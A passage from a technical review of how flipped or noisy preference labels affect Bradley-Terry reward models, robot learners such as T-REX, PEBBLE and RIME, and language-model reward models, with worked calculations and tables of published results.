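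Flipped labels are more likely to change the order of options when a learner has to infer it through a chain of comparisons. Suppose people compare A only with C, which is worse by 5, and B only with D, which is worse by 1. They also compare D with C, which is worse than D by 3. A is then 5 above C, and B is 4 above C. If 10% of labels are flipped, the learner puts A above C by 2.14 and B above C by 1.83 + 0.78, or 2.61. It wrongly ranks B above A because the large gap between A and C shrinks more than the two smaller gaps that link B to C. More labels of the same kind would not help, since most labels for each compared pair already favor the better option. Comparing A with B directly would expose the mistake. If people instead compare all pairs equally often, the learner still gets the order right, because flips reduce each option's lead in total wins by the same factor.

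Shrinkage also changes a policy trained with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Suppose an excellent answer and a terrible one differ in quality by 5, the starting model gives them with equal probability, and the penalty weight λ is 1. Between the two, a policy trained on the true scores gives the terrible answer 0.7% of the time. With 10% of labels flipped, the fitted gap is 2.14 and the policy gives the terrible answer 10.5% of the time, which is also the share of labels on that pair that prefer it. A smaller λ would restore the original behaviour for this pair but exaggerate small quality differences, which shrank proportionally less.

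### What the flips cost in data

Flips also slow learning, even if the learner knows the flip rate e and corrects for it. When two options are nearly tied, flips shrink the better option's lead in the labels to 1 − 2e of its former size, while the random variation in the count stays about the same. If e is 0.1, the lead is 0.8 times as large, and measuring it with the same relative precision takes 1 / 0.8², or about 1.6, times as many labels.

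For pairs that are not near-ties the cost is higher. How much n labels reveal about s depends on how quickly the probability of a label changes with s, compared with the random variation. Dividing the figure for clean labels by the figure for flipped ones gives the factor by which the data must grow:

cost = p′ · (1 − p′) / [(1 − 2e)² · p · (1 − p)].

At an exact tie this reduces to 1 / (1 − 2e)².

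| Flip rate | At a tie | Judge right 90% of the time before flips | Judge right 99% of the time before flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 | 2.6 | 15 |
| 30% | 6.3 | 16 | 134 |
| 40% | 25 | 68 | 607 |

The last column is so high because the reward gap on an easy pair has to be estimated from the judge's rare mistakes. A judge who is right 99% of the time makes one mistake in 100 labels, and a flip rate of 10% adds about ten more wrong labels that look the same, which makes the size of the gap very hard to measure.

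One clean label picks the winner of such a pair 99% of the time. When 10% of labels are flipped, a majority vote over five labels does about as well, at 98.9%. Finding the winner therefore takes about five times as many labels, compared with 15 times as many for estimating the size of the reward difference. The 1.6-fold increase on near-ties may still add more labels, because near-ties need hundreds even without flips, while one clean label is nearly enough to find the winner of an easy pair.

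### Pairs that people label only once

These calculations assume many labels for each pair, which language-model datasets rarely have. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a typical dataset compares each answer once, so N answers appear in N / 2 comparisons. Estimating a separate score for each answer would take at least on the order of N · ln(N) comparisons. Chatbot Arena, which ranks whole chatbots, has far more comparisons per item, with more than 1.7 million votes for 130 models.

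A reward model learns a function from answer embeddings to scores and gives similar answers similar scores, so a correct label on one pair can outweigh a wrong label on a similar pair. Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network trained this way converges to the true reward, up to an added constant, if the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, the reward varies smoothly with the embedding, and few pairs have preference probabilities near 0 or 1.

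The proof guarantees little in practice. Its error bound contains the factor n^(−a / (a + k)), where n is the amount of data, k is the embedding's dimension, and a depends on the reward's smoothness. With a = 4 and k = 1,000, a thousandfold increase in data shrinks this factor by less than 3%, and the bound also contains a logarithmic factor that grows with n. Reward models do learn from realistic amounts of data, presumably because the differences people care about occupy far fewer dimensions.

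Sun and colleagues also conclude that the compared answers should be relatively close in reward, because extreme probabilities make the size of a gap hard to estimate. Their experiments show that the answers can be too close. When they paired the two middle-ranked answers out of ten for each prompt, standard training often failed to produce a useful reward model, but pairing the best and worst answers worked well. Both results are compatible with the earlier calculation, in which a pair is most informative at β · d ≈ 2.4, well away from a tie.

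With few relevant labels, wrong ones may not average out. Suppose only 20 comparisons show how much people dislike a rare fault, each has a clear winner, and each label has a 10% chance of being flipped. On average, two labels will be wrong, and two wrong labels give the usual fitted gap of 2.2. But 13% of the time four or more will be wrong, and the gap will be 1.4 or less. Another 12% of the time none will be wrong, and the labels will not limit the gap. The learner could therefore treat two equally serious faults very differently by chance.

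A large network can also memorise individual errors. Fitted gaps have a ceiling because the model has to give one answer for many similar pairs. A network with enough capacity, trained repeatedly on the same labels, can instead learn that one pair is an exception and score the worse answer higher. Wrong labels on easy pairs contribute most to this, because the slope of the loss is close to 1 for them and close to 0 for correct labels. If all pairs have clear winners and 10% of labels are flipped at random, a model that learned only the general pattern could not reach an average loss below 0.33. A training loss well below that would be a sign of memorisation, and the scores would then become more extreme instead of shrinking. The harm to new answers depends on how much the memorised exceptions affect their scores, which the likelihood calculations can't predict.

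### Keeping the order without the Bradley-Terry model

Many uses of a reward model need only the order of the options. For example, a system that writes several answers and returns the highest-scoring one would return the same answer if all the scores were squared, as long as they are positive. Sun and colleagues therefore ask how much of the Bradley-Terry model is necessary. They assume only that the probability of a correct label is at least one half and rises with the quality gap. The Bradley-Terry model and Thurstone's Gaussian model both satisfy these assumptions.

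If the better option wins more than half the time in every pair, the rule that predicts the most labels correctly follows the true order. Constant-flip noise below 50% also meets this condition, even though its error rate does not depend on the gap between the two options.

The formal guarantee is much weaker. If a model agrees with nearly all the noisy labels, it must also agree with the true order on most pairs. But even a perfect model disagrees with the labels that are wrong. By the theorem's formula, if 1% of labels are wrong, the guarantee covers the order of at most 60% of pairs, and at a noise rate of 6.25% it covers none. Human noise rates are probably higher than that in most preference datasets, so the reasons to expect the fitted reward to get the order right are the simpler argument and experiments.

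Sun and colleagues tested training a reward model on single answers instead of pairs. They labeled each preferred answer a win and each rejected one a loss, trained an ordinary classifier to predict wins, and used its log-odds as the reward. As with the Cleanlab estimates for HH-RLHF, splitting the pairs means that a poor answer counts as good if it was compared with a worse one. The classifier can still rank answers well, because a better answer wins more often against similar opponents.

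The experiments used six language models, two sets of prompts and 40,000 simulated labels at error rates from 5% to 38%, with an existing reward model as the reference standard. The researchers then had each new reward model pick the best of 500 answers. The Bradley-Terry model did better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong, but the classifier's performance fell less as errors became more common. This is surprising because the simulated errors followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Consistency is a guarantee about unlimited data, and with 40,000 labels a method with a less accurate error model can evidently do better. The reward models were small and trained on fixed embeddings, so the two methods may rank differently when developers train a whole language model as the reward model.

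### When the learner has the wrong model of the judge

Constant flips are one simple way the learner's model of the judge can be wrong. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) ask more generally whether a nearly correct model of human behaviour leads to a nearly correct inferred reward. They study demonstrations, in which a person performs the task, rather than comparisons, but the method is similar because the learner again chooses the reward that makes the recorded human choices most probable.

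Hong and colleagues show that a small error in the assumed model of the human can cause a large error in the learned reward. For any task with continuous actions, any set of demonstrations and any margin, however small, they can construct a human who differs from the assumed model by less than that margin in every situation but leads the learner to a reward whose squared error is more than half the largest possible value. The construction changes the person's behaviour at exactly the actions that appear in the data, which Hong and colleagues reasonably consider unlikely to happen in practice.

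Their second answer is more encouraging. Suppose that the logarithm of the probability of each action, seen as a function of the reward's parameters, curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount c, for both the real and the assumed human. The expected squared error in the reward is then at most

(2 / c) · D,

where D is the average divergence between real and assumed behaviour. Halving the error in the human model halves the bound. Roughly, the condition requires that raising the reward of chocolate never makes someone switch from chocolate to vanilla. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that violates it, but in their tests on grid worlds and a lunar-landing game, small errors in the human model did not produce large errors in the reward. One of these tests used data from real people.

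The bound transfers poorly to noisy comparisons. For a Bradley-Terry judge, the curvature at a given gap is p · (1 − p). If gaps can reach 5, c is at most 0.0066 and the factor 2 / c is about 300, so a small error in the model of the judge could still allow a large error in the reward. Constant-flip noise does not meet the condition, because the log-probability of a wrong label levels off at ln(e) as the gap grows instead of continuing to curve downwards.

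Other work suggests that the type of mistake matters more than its exact size. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports simulations in which the inferred reward was much worse when the learner assumed that people choose better actions with exponentially higher probability, as in Luce's rule, but they actually had other biases. A learner that knew the person was short-sighted, but not how short-sighted, often did much better. If the same is true of comparisons, finding out whether judges respond to summed reward or to regret is more important than measuring β precisely.

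In the worst case, the learner moves in the wrong direction. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) considers a robot that is mistaken about which options a person had, for example when it watches someone pick a snack at a supermarket. In extreme cases, the robot can treat the person's choice as the worst option available and update strongly towards the opposite reward. Comparisons leave less room for this error because the program itself presents the two options. But a program that recorded them in the wrong order would also update towards the opposite reward.

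### From scores to behaviour

A policy favours the answers with the highest scores, and these scores are more likely than average to be too high. Suppose the quality of candidate answers and the errors in their scores are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. If a system keeps the best-scoring of 100 answers, its score is on average 3.5 above the mean, but its quality is only 1.8 above. With perfect scores, its quality would be 2.5 above. In this idealised case, choosing from more answers still improves quality, although half of the apparent gain is error. Quality can fall if the largest errors are on unusual answers, which few comparisons cover.

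Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four options in which a policy that picks the highest fitted score falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons there are. This happens because an option that wins its only comparison by mistake gets the highest score the fit allows, and more labels on the other options don't correct it. Their remedy, which they call pessimism, subtracts an allowance for uncertainty from each score. The shortfall then shrinks in proportion to 1 / √n, where n is the number of comparisons. They see the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model as a practical substitute, since it discourages answers unlike those that people have compared.

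Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, measured how the quality of the selected answers depends on the number of labels, with and without errors. They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the reference standard. They generated 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, formed 300,000 pairs and trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of them. To introduce errors, they drew each label from the Bradley-Terry model, which changed 33.6% of the 300,000 labels. A judge would make errors at that rate if β · d were about 0.7 for every pair, which suggests that many pairs must have been close.

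They then used each reward model to choose among up to 8,192 answers to new prompts. Their theory predicts that, with M labels, the best achievable gain in quality grows roughly in proportion to √ln(M), and that errors which follow the Bradley-Terry model change the constant of proportionality but not the shape of the curve. A curve of this form explained 97.0% to 99.2% of the variation without noise and 94.7% to 96.3% with it. Linear and square-root growth fitted far worse in both cases. With noise, however, they could not distinguish √ln(M) from ln(M) using the data, and ln(M) fitted slightly better for the smallest reward model.

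These percentages describe the curve's shape, not its height, so they don't measure how much the errors lowered quality. The researchers also used the reference model to find the best number of answers to choose from, which a developer with only noisy labels could not do. They tested the largest of the three small reward models, with 4 billion parameters, only on clean labels. Because each reward model was trained on every label only once, the experiment hardly tests what happens when a network memorises errors. The theory also doesn't match the experiment closely, because its proof compares each answer with many others so that errors average out, while each answer in the experiment appeared in only one pair.

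The slow growth of √ln(M) suggests why wrong labels might do limited harm in large datasets. Suppose errors only reduced the effective number of labels, so that 300,000 noisy labels were equivalent to 30,000 clean ones. If the gain were exactly proportional to √ln(M), it would be about 10% smaller than with 300,000 clean labels. Making up that 10% would require ten times as many labels of the same noisy quality.

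## How much noise robot and game-playing learners tolerate

The likelihood calculations predict that random flips shrink the gaps between fitted scores and raise the number of labels needed, but usually don't change how the scores are ordered. The calculations can't predict whether a robot trained on those scores will walk, which researchers have tested mostly in simulators, by corrupting computed labels and measuring the trained policy's true reward. In this section, a wrong label means one that contradicts the simulator's reward or the game's score, unless noted otherwise.

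The results vary widely. Flipping 10% of the labels roughly halved the score of one robot, while other learners lost little at 20%.

### Ranked recordings with some pairs out of order

*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) provides an early test. Its method, T-REX, learns a reward from a small set of recordings ranked from worst to best, with no further labels during training. It repeatedly draws two recordings, cuts a short clip from each, and marks the clip from the higher-ranked recording as better. It then fits a Bradley-Terry reward model to these comparisons and trains a policy on the learned reward.

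The noise test used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that should move forward as fast as possible without falling. The training data were 5,000 pairs of clips cut from nine ranked recordings of poor hopping. With the correct ranking, the trained robot travelled a distance of 15.1, compared with 3.7 in the best recording and 15.9 for a robot trained on the true reward.

They then added errors by randomly swapping neighbouring recordings in the ranking. Performance held up fairly well until about 15% of the pairs were in the wrong order (roughly five of the 36 pairs that nine recordings can form), then declined gradually.

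The 15% is hard to compare with other noise rates. Swapping neighbours mostly misorders recordings of similar rank, so these errors are probably milder than random flips. But a good recording can contain a bad clip, so some of the 5,000 clip labels were wrong before the researchers made any swaps.

Brown and colleagues also collected rankings from people. For each of eight Atari games, they made 12 recordings, showed them in pairs to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, and took the most common of six answers per pair. They dropped pairs with no clear majority, which left 54 to 59 labels per game.

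| Game | Crowd labels that were right | Best recording | Score after training on the true ranking | Score after training on crowd labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 88.1% | 32 | 221 | 253 |
| Space Invaders | 84.7% | 600 | 1,033 | 1,005 |
| Seaquest | 80.4% | 600 | 747 | 655 |
| Pong | 79.6% | −6 | −2 | −13 |
| Hero | 77.6% | 13,235 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Q*bert | 75.9% | 800 | 32,346 | 66,082 |
| Beam Rider | 63.0% | 1,332 | 3,336 | 3,457 |
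| Enduro | 58.6% | 84 | 587 | 0.03 |

With crowd labels, the policy beat the best recording in five of the eight games, compared with seven when the ranking was correct. It fell short in Hero either way, so the crowd's errors account only for the failures in Enduro and Pong. Enduro's labels were barely better than guesses, since 58 coin tosses would match the true order at least as often about 12% of the time.

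The noise rate doesn't reliably predict how well the learner does in the other games. In Beam Rider, it did as well with 37% of the labels wrong as with none wrong, but in Pong it did much worse with 20% wrong. The workers may have confused different kinds of recordings in the two games, but the overall accuracy can't show whether they did. The scores also overstate typical performance, because each one comes from the best of three training runs.

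### B-Pref's simulated teachers

T-REX learns from recordings made in advance. Most robot learners instead collect labels as they train, and before 2021 researchers usually tested them with labels from a program that never made mistakes. Lee and colleagues built the B-Pref benchmark to replace this program with less reliable ones. Their simulated teacher handles a pair of clips in four steps.

1. If neither clip's total reward reaches a threshold, the teacher discards the pair.
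2. If the two totals differ by less than a second threshold, it answers "equally good".
3. Otherwise it chooses a clip using the Bradley-Terry formula with inverse temperature β. It can give later moments in the clip more weight by discounting each earlier step by a factor γ.
4. It reverses the choice with probability ε.

The Oracle teacher always prefers the clip with the higher true reward. Each of the other five teachers changes one setting. Skip uses the first threshold and Equal uses the second. Stoc sets β to 1, so its errors follow the Bradley-Terry model. Myopic sets γ to 0.9, which gives the last seven steps of a 50-step clip more than half the total weight. Mistake sets ε to 0.1, which produces constant-flip noise.

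The thresholds are 10% of the reward that the current policy earns in an average clip, so they rise as the robot improves. If the policy earns 30, Equal treats totals that differ by less than 3 as a tie. Lee and colleagues chose this rule because rewards have different scales in different tasks. They did not rescale β in the same way, so the Stoc teacher errs more often in some tasks than in others. They don't report how many of Stoc's labels were wrong.

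They tested two learners. PrefPPO is their version of Christiano and colleagues' method, with a newer reinforcement-learning algorithm. PEBBLE first lets the robot explore without any labels, so that its early clips are varied enough to be worth comparing. It also keeps old experience and rescores it whenever the reward model changes, so it needs less new experience. The tasks were walking with two legs (Walker), walking with four (Quadruped), and using a robot arm to press a button or sweep an object into a hole. The walking tasks used up to 2,000 labels and the arm tasks up to 20,000.

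PEBBLE did better than PrefPPO in most tests. Both learned fairly well from the Oracle, Equal and Skip teachers, but "often suffer from poor performance" with Mistake and Stoc. The Stoc result suggests that even errors that follow the Bradley-Terry model can noticeably harm a learner with only a few hundred or a few thousand labels.

### Why calling a near-tie a tie can help

On Quadruped, both learners did better with the Equal and Skip teachers than with the Oracle, which never makes a mistake. Lee and colleagues do not explain this, but the loss function suggests a reason for the Equal result. The loss for an "equally good" answer is lowest when the two clips have the same score, so training on that answer moves their scores closer together. The learner can therefore use Equal's labels to learn which score gaps are small, which it cannot get directly from the Oracle's labels because they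 give only the order of the clips.

Skip may help for a different reason. It discards pairs in which both clips are poor, so the remaining labels contain more information about good behaviour.

In *RIME*, Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) later ran PEBBLE with the same teachers and reported numerical scores. The maximum score in both walking tasks is 1,000.

| Teacher | Walker | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|
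| Oracle | 877 | 620 |
| Equal | 931 | 743 |
| Skip | 904 | 776 |
| Myopic | 763 | 623 |

The pattern is the same, but the evidence for Quadruped is weak. Each score averages only five runs, and the runs with perfect labels varied so much (a standard deviation of 194) that the Equal teacher's lead could be due to chance. Its lead on Walker is smaller but more reliable.

### How RIME filters and reverses labels

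To help PEBBLE handle the Mistake teacher, Cheng and colleagues added a filter, a way to reverse suspicious labels, and a better starting point for the reward model.

The filter relies on neural networks' tendency to learn general patterns before they memorise exceptions. A label that strongly contradicts the model's prediction early in training is therefore more likely to be wrong. For a label that picks one of the clips, the contradiction is measured by the label's cross-entropy loss.

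To set the cutoff, suppose no correct label has a loss above ρ. The model then gives every correct answer a probability of at least exp(−ρ), which leaves at most 1 − exp(−ρ) for the wrong answer. The loss of a wrong label must be at least

−ln(1 − exp(−ρ)) ≈ −ln ρ + ρ / 2.

If ρ is 0.3, the model gives each correct answer a probability of at least 74%, and any wrong label has a loss of at least 1.35. Nobody knows which labels are correct, so RIME sets ρ to the largest loss among the labels it kept in the previous round. It then adds an allowance proportional to the spread of the losses. This allowance shrinks during training, so the filter accepts higher losses at first, when the robot's behaviour is changing and even correct labels can have high losses.

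RIME keeps labels whose loss is below the cutoff. It reverses any label with a loss above 6.9, which means the model gave the recorded answer a probability below one in 1,000. It ignores labels in between and checks them again in later rounds.

RIME's filter is strict by the end of training. The cutoff settled at 0.97 on Walker and 0.71 on the button-pressing task, which correspond to probabilities of 38% and 49%. On the button-pressing task, RIME was therefore ignoring or reversing nearly every label that contradicted its reward model. This works well if the model is mostly right by then, but if the model is wrong early on, RIME could discard the labels that would correct it.

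The reward model's starting point therefore matters. PEBBLE starts with an untrained reward model, while RIME first trains its model to predict the robot's exploration bonus, which Cheng and colleagues call a warm start. They removed each component of RIME in turn and measured the effect with 30% of labels flipped, using 1,000 labels on Walker and 20,000 on button-pressing.

| Version | Walker | Button-press success |
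|---|---|---|
| Full RIME | 741 | 80.0% |
| Without reversal | 693 | 51.4% |
| Without the filter | 492 | 35.1% |
| Without the warm start | 457 | 64.7% |
| PEBBLE (none of the three) | 431 | 22.0% |

The filter suits random flips better than the errors that the Plackett-Luce model predicts. When two options are nearly tied, the model gives each a probability of about one half, so a wrong label has about the same loss as a right one and the filter can't tell them apart. The filter can catch errors on clear pairs, but if those errors follow the Bradley-Terry model, removing them would exaggerate the gaps between options. Cheng and colleagues tested RIME with all of B-Pref's teachers except Stoc, the only one whose errors follow that model.

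### Scores as errors rise from 10% to 30%

The main comparison in Cheng and colleagues' paper makes noise look less harmful than it is, because they doubled the number of labels once the error rate reached 20%. Their tests with a fixed number of labels measure the effect of noise more fairly. Walker and Quadruped scores are again out of 1,000, and the other scores are success rates. In the Hammer task, a robot arm hammers a screw into a wall.

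| Task and number of labels | Learner | No errors | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, 500 | PEBBLE | 877 | 749 | 490 | 230 |
| Walker, 500 | RIME | 959 | 909 | 806 | 493 |
| Quadruped, 2,000 | PEBBLE | 620 | 292 | 171 | 125 |
| Quadruped, 2,000 | RIME | 678 | 484 | 400 | 117 |
| Button-press, 10,000 | PEBBLE | 100% | 93.1% | 21.6% | 17.8% |
| Button-press, 10,000 | RIME | 100% | 99.9% | 92.2% | 38.8% |
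| Hammer, 20,000 | PEBBLE | 37.5% | 36.6% | 20.0% | 15.7% |
| Hammer, 20,000 | RIME | 56.0% | 46.5% | 41.2% | 1.8% |

Cheng and colleagues don't state how many labels they used for the error-free runs, so the first column of scores may not be exactly comparable with the others. Each score is the average of five runs, and the Hammer runs varied so much that only large differences between Hammer scores are meaningful.

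Researchers often repeat the claim that 10% of wrong labels is enough to ruin performance, which is fair for Quadruped but exaggerated for the other three tasks in the table. With 10% of labels flipped, PEBBLE lost 53% of its score on Quadruped, about 15% on Walker, 7% on button-pressing and almost nothing on Hammer, where it was already doing badly. Cheng and colleagues repeat the claim and credit B-Pref. In B-Pref, Lee and colleagues plot the effect of the Mistake teacher but give no figures for it in their text, and their warning about poor performance covers Mistake and Stoc together.

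At a 20% error rate, PEBBLE's success rate at button-pressing fell from 93.1% to 21.6%. RIME still succeeded 92.2% of the time at 20%, but only 38.8% of the time at 30%. On Quadruped and Hammer, RIME did no better than PEBBLE at 30%.

At an error rate of 30%, doubling the number of labels restored much of RIME's lost performance. Its success rate at button-pressing rose from 38.8% to 80.0%, its Walker score from 493 to 741, and its Quadruped score from 117 to 301. PEBBLE's Walker score rose from 230 to 431, but its success rate at button-pressing hardly improved, from 17.8% to 22.0%.

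The formula for how many labels are needed at each noise level roughly predicts the size of RIME's recovery. Going from 20% to 30% flipped labels multiplies the number needed by 2.3 on near-ties and by somewhat more on clear pairs. Doubling the labels should therefore bring the score at 30% close to the score at 20% but still below it, and this happened in all three tasks.

The formula fits less well at higher error rates. With 30% of labels flipped, RIME scored 741 on Walker with 1,000 labels. With 40% flipped, it scored 498 with 1,000 labels and only 555 with 10,000. By the formula, going from 30% to 40% should require about four times as many labels for near-ties, so 10,000 labels should have been more than enough to match the 741. RIME may have failed to use information that the labels contained, possibly because its filter started from a poor reward model and then kept the labels that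 agreed with it.

Cheng and colleagues judged that RIME failed on Walker with 45% of labels flipped and on Cheetah, a running task, with 40% flipped. They also ran Walker with 50% of labels flipped, which makes the labels random. RIME still scored 145 with 5,000 labels and 217 with 10,000, presumably because a robot that has learned to explore moves around a little whatever the labels are. So PEBBLE's score of 230 with 30% of labels flipped may mean that it learned almost nothing from its labels.

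### Five students and a backflip

Cheng and colleagues also tested RIME with people. They asked five students with no robotics background to train Hopper to do backflips, and gave them no other guidance. Each student gave 100 labels to RIME and 100 to PEBBLE. The program mixed the two sets of clips, so the students didn't know which learner they were teaching.

Almost 40% of the students' labels contradicted the reference standard, a backflip reward that Christiano and colleagues had written by hand. RIME still learned to do several backflips in a row and did significantly better than PEBBLE.

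This looks inconsistent with RIME's failure on Cheetah at the same error rate and with ten times as many labels. The likely explanation is that the students' errors weren't random flips. If they had been, the 100 labels could have contained at most about as much information as three error-free answers, which hardly seems enough for a robot to learn a backflip. The students may have made most of their errors on near-ties, which would do little harm, or they may have judged by a sensible standard that the hand-written reward didn't capture. Cheng and colleagues don't report how far apart the disputed clips were, so we can't tell which explanation is right. The result is encouraging for learners that use human labels, but it doesn't show that such learners can tolerate 40% noise in general.

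### The 2026 test on Quadruped

Newer learners have since outperformed those tested from 2019 to 2024. In a more recent test, Yang and colleagues used a method that learns from a fixed set of recordings and never controls the robot during training. It first learns from the recordings, without any labels, which future situations each action tends to lead to. It then uses the labels to search for the goal that best fits people's choices, and adjusts what it learned in the first stage to suit that goal. Most of the learning happens before the first label, so the method has less to learn from the labels.

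The method was trained on four Quadruped tasks (walking, running, standing and jumping) with 2,000 labels per task from a simulated teacher. Without added errors, it averaged 847 out of 1,000, compared with 631 for the best of five older methods. When labels were flipped at random, its score declined gradually up to a noise rate of 20%, where it was still ahead of all the older methods. Results on Walker were similar, with a noticeable drop only at 20%.

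A separate test raised the noise rate further and compared the paper's method with one older method, DPPO. As the rate approached 50%, both methods' scores fell and the gap between them narrowed. At 50% the labels are random, so they can't help any method. The gradual decline before that point is more informative, since PEBBLE had lost about half its Quadruped score at 10%.

Having more labels than needed may explain part of the difference. When Yang and colleagues cut the number of error-free labels on Quadruped from 2,000 to 200, the average score fell by only about 10%. By the formula for how much extra data label noise requires, 2,000 labels with 20% flipped are equivalent to roughly 700 clean ones on near-ties and 340 on pairs that a judge would get right 90% of the time. Both numbers are above 200, so we would expect the flipped labels to lower the score only modestly. The comparison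 is approximate because the test with 200 labels also used a smaller set of clips.

Yang and colleagues ran the high-noise test to explain their results with human labels on Adroit, and concluded that poor labels were the main limit on their method's performance there. The test can't establish this, because human labels that contradict a simulator's reward aren't necessarily random flips.

### Why there is no single threshold

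Each of these experiments would give a different figure for the percentage of wrong labels that learners tolerate.

| Learner and task | Labels | Type of error | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-REX, Hopper | 36 ranked pairs | Neighbours swapped | Held up to about 15% |
| PEBBLE, Quadruped | 2,000 | Random flips | Lost about half its score at 10% |
| PEBBLE, button-press | 10,000 | Random flips | Collapsed between 10% and 20% |
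| RIME, button-press | 10,000 | Random flips | Collapsed between 20% and 30% |
| RIME, button-press | 20,000 | Random flips | Still succeeded 80% of the time at 30% |
| Yang and colleagues' method, Quadruped | 2,000 | Random flips | Declined gradually up to 20% |

The two RIME rows differ only in the number of labels. If a learner has more labels than it needs, flips use up the surplus before they affect behaviour. A learner that is short of labels, as PEBBLE seems to have been on Quadruped, has no surplus. A claim about tolerance therefore means little without both the number of labels used and the number the learner would need if none were wrong.

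How much noise a learner appears to tolerate also depends on how its performance is scored. A success rate can drop suddenly, because an arm that stops just short of the button fails completely, while a walking score falls gradually as the robot slows down. T-REX passed the test of beating the best recording in five games, but that can be an easy standard when the recordings are poor. Narcomey, Tsoi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Human Preferences Over Robot Behavior as Soft Planning Constraints*, simulated the users of a household robot and tested whether a network could identify each user's preferences, such as whether to leave the kitchen cupboards closed. A network could pass that test without improving the robot's behaviour, or narrowly fail it without making the behaviour much worse.

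The type of error is the hardest difference to adjust for. Most of these experiments flipped labels at random. If human errors mostly fall on near-ties, learners should tolerate more of them than of random flips. Narcomey and colleagues used errors that follow the Bradley-Terry formula, as did B-Pref's Stoc teacher. But to measure how much the type of error matters, a researcher would have to train the same learner on the same number of labels with each type, at the same noise rate. B-Pref's Mistake and Stoc teachers come close, but Mistake gets 10% of its labels wrong in every task, while Stoc's error rate depends on the scale of the reward and the clips the robot produces.

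## How much noise language-model training tolerates

Language models, like robots, can learn from labels that are often wrong, but the limit depends on what researchers measure. A reward model usually ranks answers almost as well when 30% of its labels are randomly flipped. A policy trained on noisy labels gets worse slowly up to an error rate of about 30% and quickly above 40%. The flip rate and the error rate are not directly comparable, because the flips were added to human labels that already contained errors, while the error rate includes every error.

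Most of the experiments use constant-flip noise, which swaps the preferred and rejected answers in a randomly chosen share of the pairs. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) calls this a standard protocol.

### Reward-model accuracy with 30% of labels flipped

Shen and colleagues trained reward models on HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF and LMSYS, a set of Chatbot Arena votes. They started from four language models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. The table shows how much of its best accuracy on held-out pairs each reward model kept when 30% of the training labels were flipped.

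| Labels | Opt-350m | TinyLlama-1B | Llama2-7B | Llama2-7B-chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 88.6% | 90.1% | 78.9% | 92.7% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 92.6% | 94.4% | 84.9% | 90.7% |
| UltraFeedback | 95.0% | 95.4% | 93.3% | 93.6% |
| LMSYS | 94.9% | 95.4% | 94.6% | 92.4% |

Shen and colleagues conclude that accuracy is largely unaffected until 30% to 40% of labels are flipped. That is fair for UltraFeedback and LMSYS, but it overstates the noise tolerance of the weakest case, Llama2-7B on HH-RLHF, which kept 78.9% of its best accuracy. If its best accuracy was 65%, it was then right on about 51% of pairs, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. The chat version of the same model kept 92.7% of its best accuracy, perhaps because its developers had already trained it on part of HH-RLHF.

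Training probably tolerates some of the noise because the datasets have more labels than they need. On HH-RLHF, 10% to 25% of the labels were enough to reach 95% of full accuracy, depending on the model. By the earlier formula for the effect of flips, a set with 30% of its labels flipped is about as informative on near-ties as a clean set 16% of its size. That is within the 10% to 25% range, so models trained on HH-RLHF with 30% flipped should have kept roughly 95% of their accuracy, but every model kept less. The formula treats flips only as a reduction in the number of labels, so it leaves out any harm from memorising wrong ones.

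The flips also reduced the calibration error on UltraFeedback from 0.183 to 0.086 by pushing predicted probabilities towards 50%. Calibration error is the average difference between a model's predicted probabilities and how often it is right. A lower error doesn't necessarily make a model better at choosing answers, because a model that gives every pair a probability of 50% can have no calibration error and still be useless for that purpose.

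### Newer and larger reward models

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) repeated the flipping test on HH-RLHF with two more models, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion). With 10% of labels flipped, accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points. DeBERTa's accuracy stayed above 61% until 30% of labels were flipped, and fell to chance when 50% were flipped.

The rankings changed more than the accuracy did. With 10% of labels flipped, the reward model ranked 11% of the test pairs differently from one trained on the original labels. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, so about 6% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between training runs.

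Wu also measured the average margin, which is the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's. It halved at about 16% flips for DeBERTa and 33% for Gemma. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a small margin should halve at 25% flips and a margin of 3 at 15%, so the DeBERTa result is plausible for pairs with fairly clear winners. The Gemma figure is higher than Bradley-Terry allows for any margin, but it comes from a fitted curve with no measurements between 30% and 50%, so the exact value deserves little weight.

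Larger models do not solve the problem. Pan and colleagues trained point-wise reward models on PKU-SafeRLHF labels with added flips, using language models of several sizes. With ordinary training, going from 7 to 72 billion parameters in the Qwen2.5 family raised the share of variance explained from 0.648 to 0.686. The gain for Llama 2 was about the same. The tests did not include the same models trained on unflipped labels, so we can't tell how much of the remaining error came from the flips.

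### A quarter of labels replaced at random

One result for an 8-billion-parameter model is less encouraging than it looks. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on HelpSteer2, where annotators rate each pair of answers on a seven-point scale from −3 (the first is much worse) to +3 (the first is much better). The training method uses both the direction and the strength of each preference. They report that the model performs as well with 25% random noise as without it.

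A "random" rating here is a uniform draw from the seven levels that replaces the original rating. If the original favoured one answer, the replacement favours the other with probability 3/7, favours the same one with probability 3/7, and is a tie with probability 1/7. Replacing 25% of the ratings therefore reverses only about 11% of all ratings. As with random answers to a two-way choice, the effect on the direction of the labels should be about the same as flipping half the replaced share, or 12.5% of all ratings.

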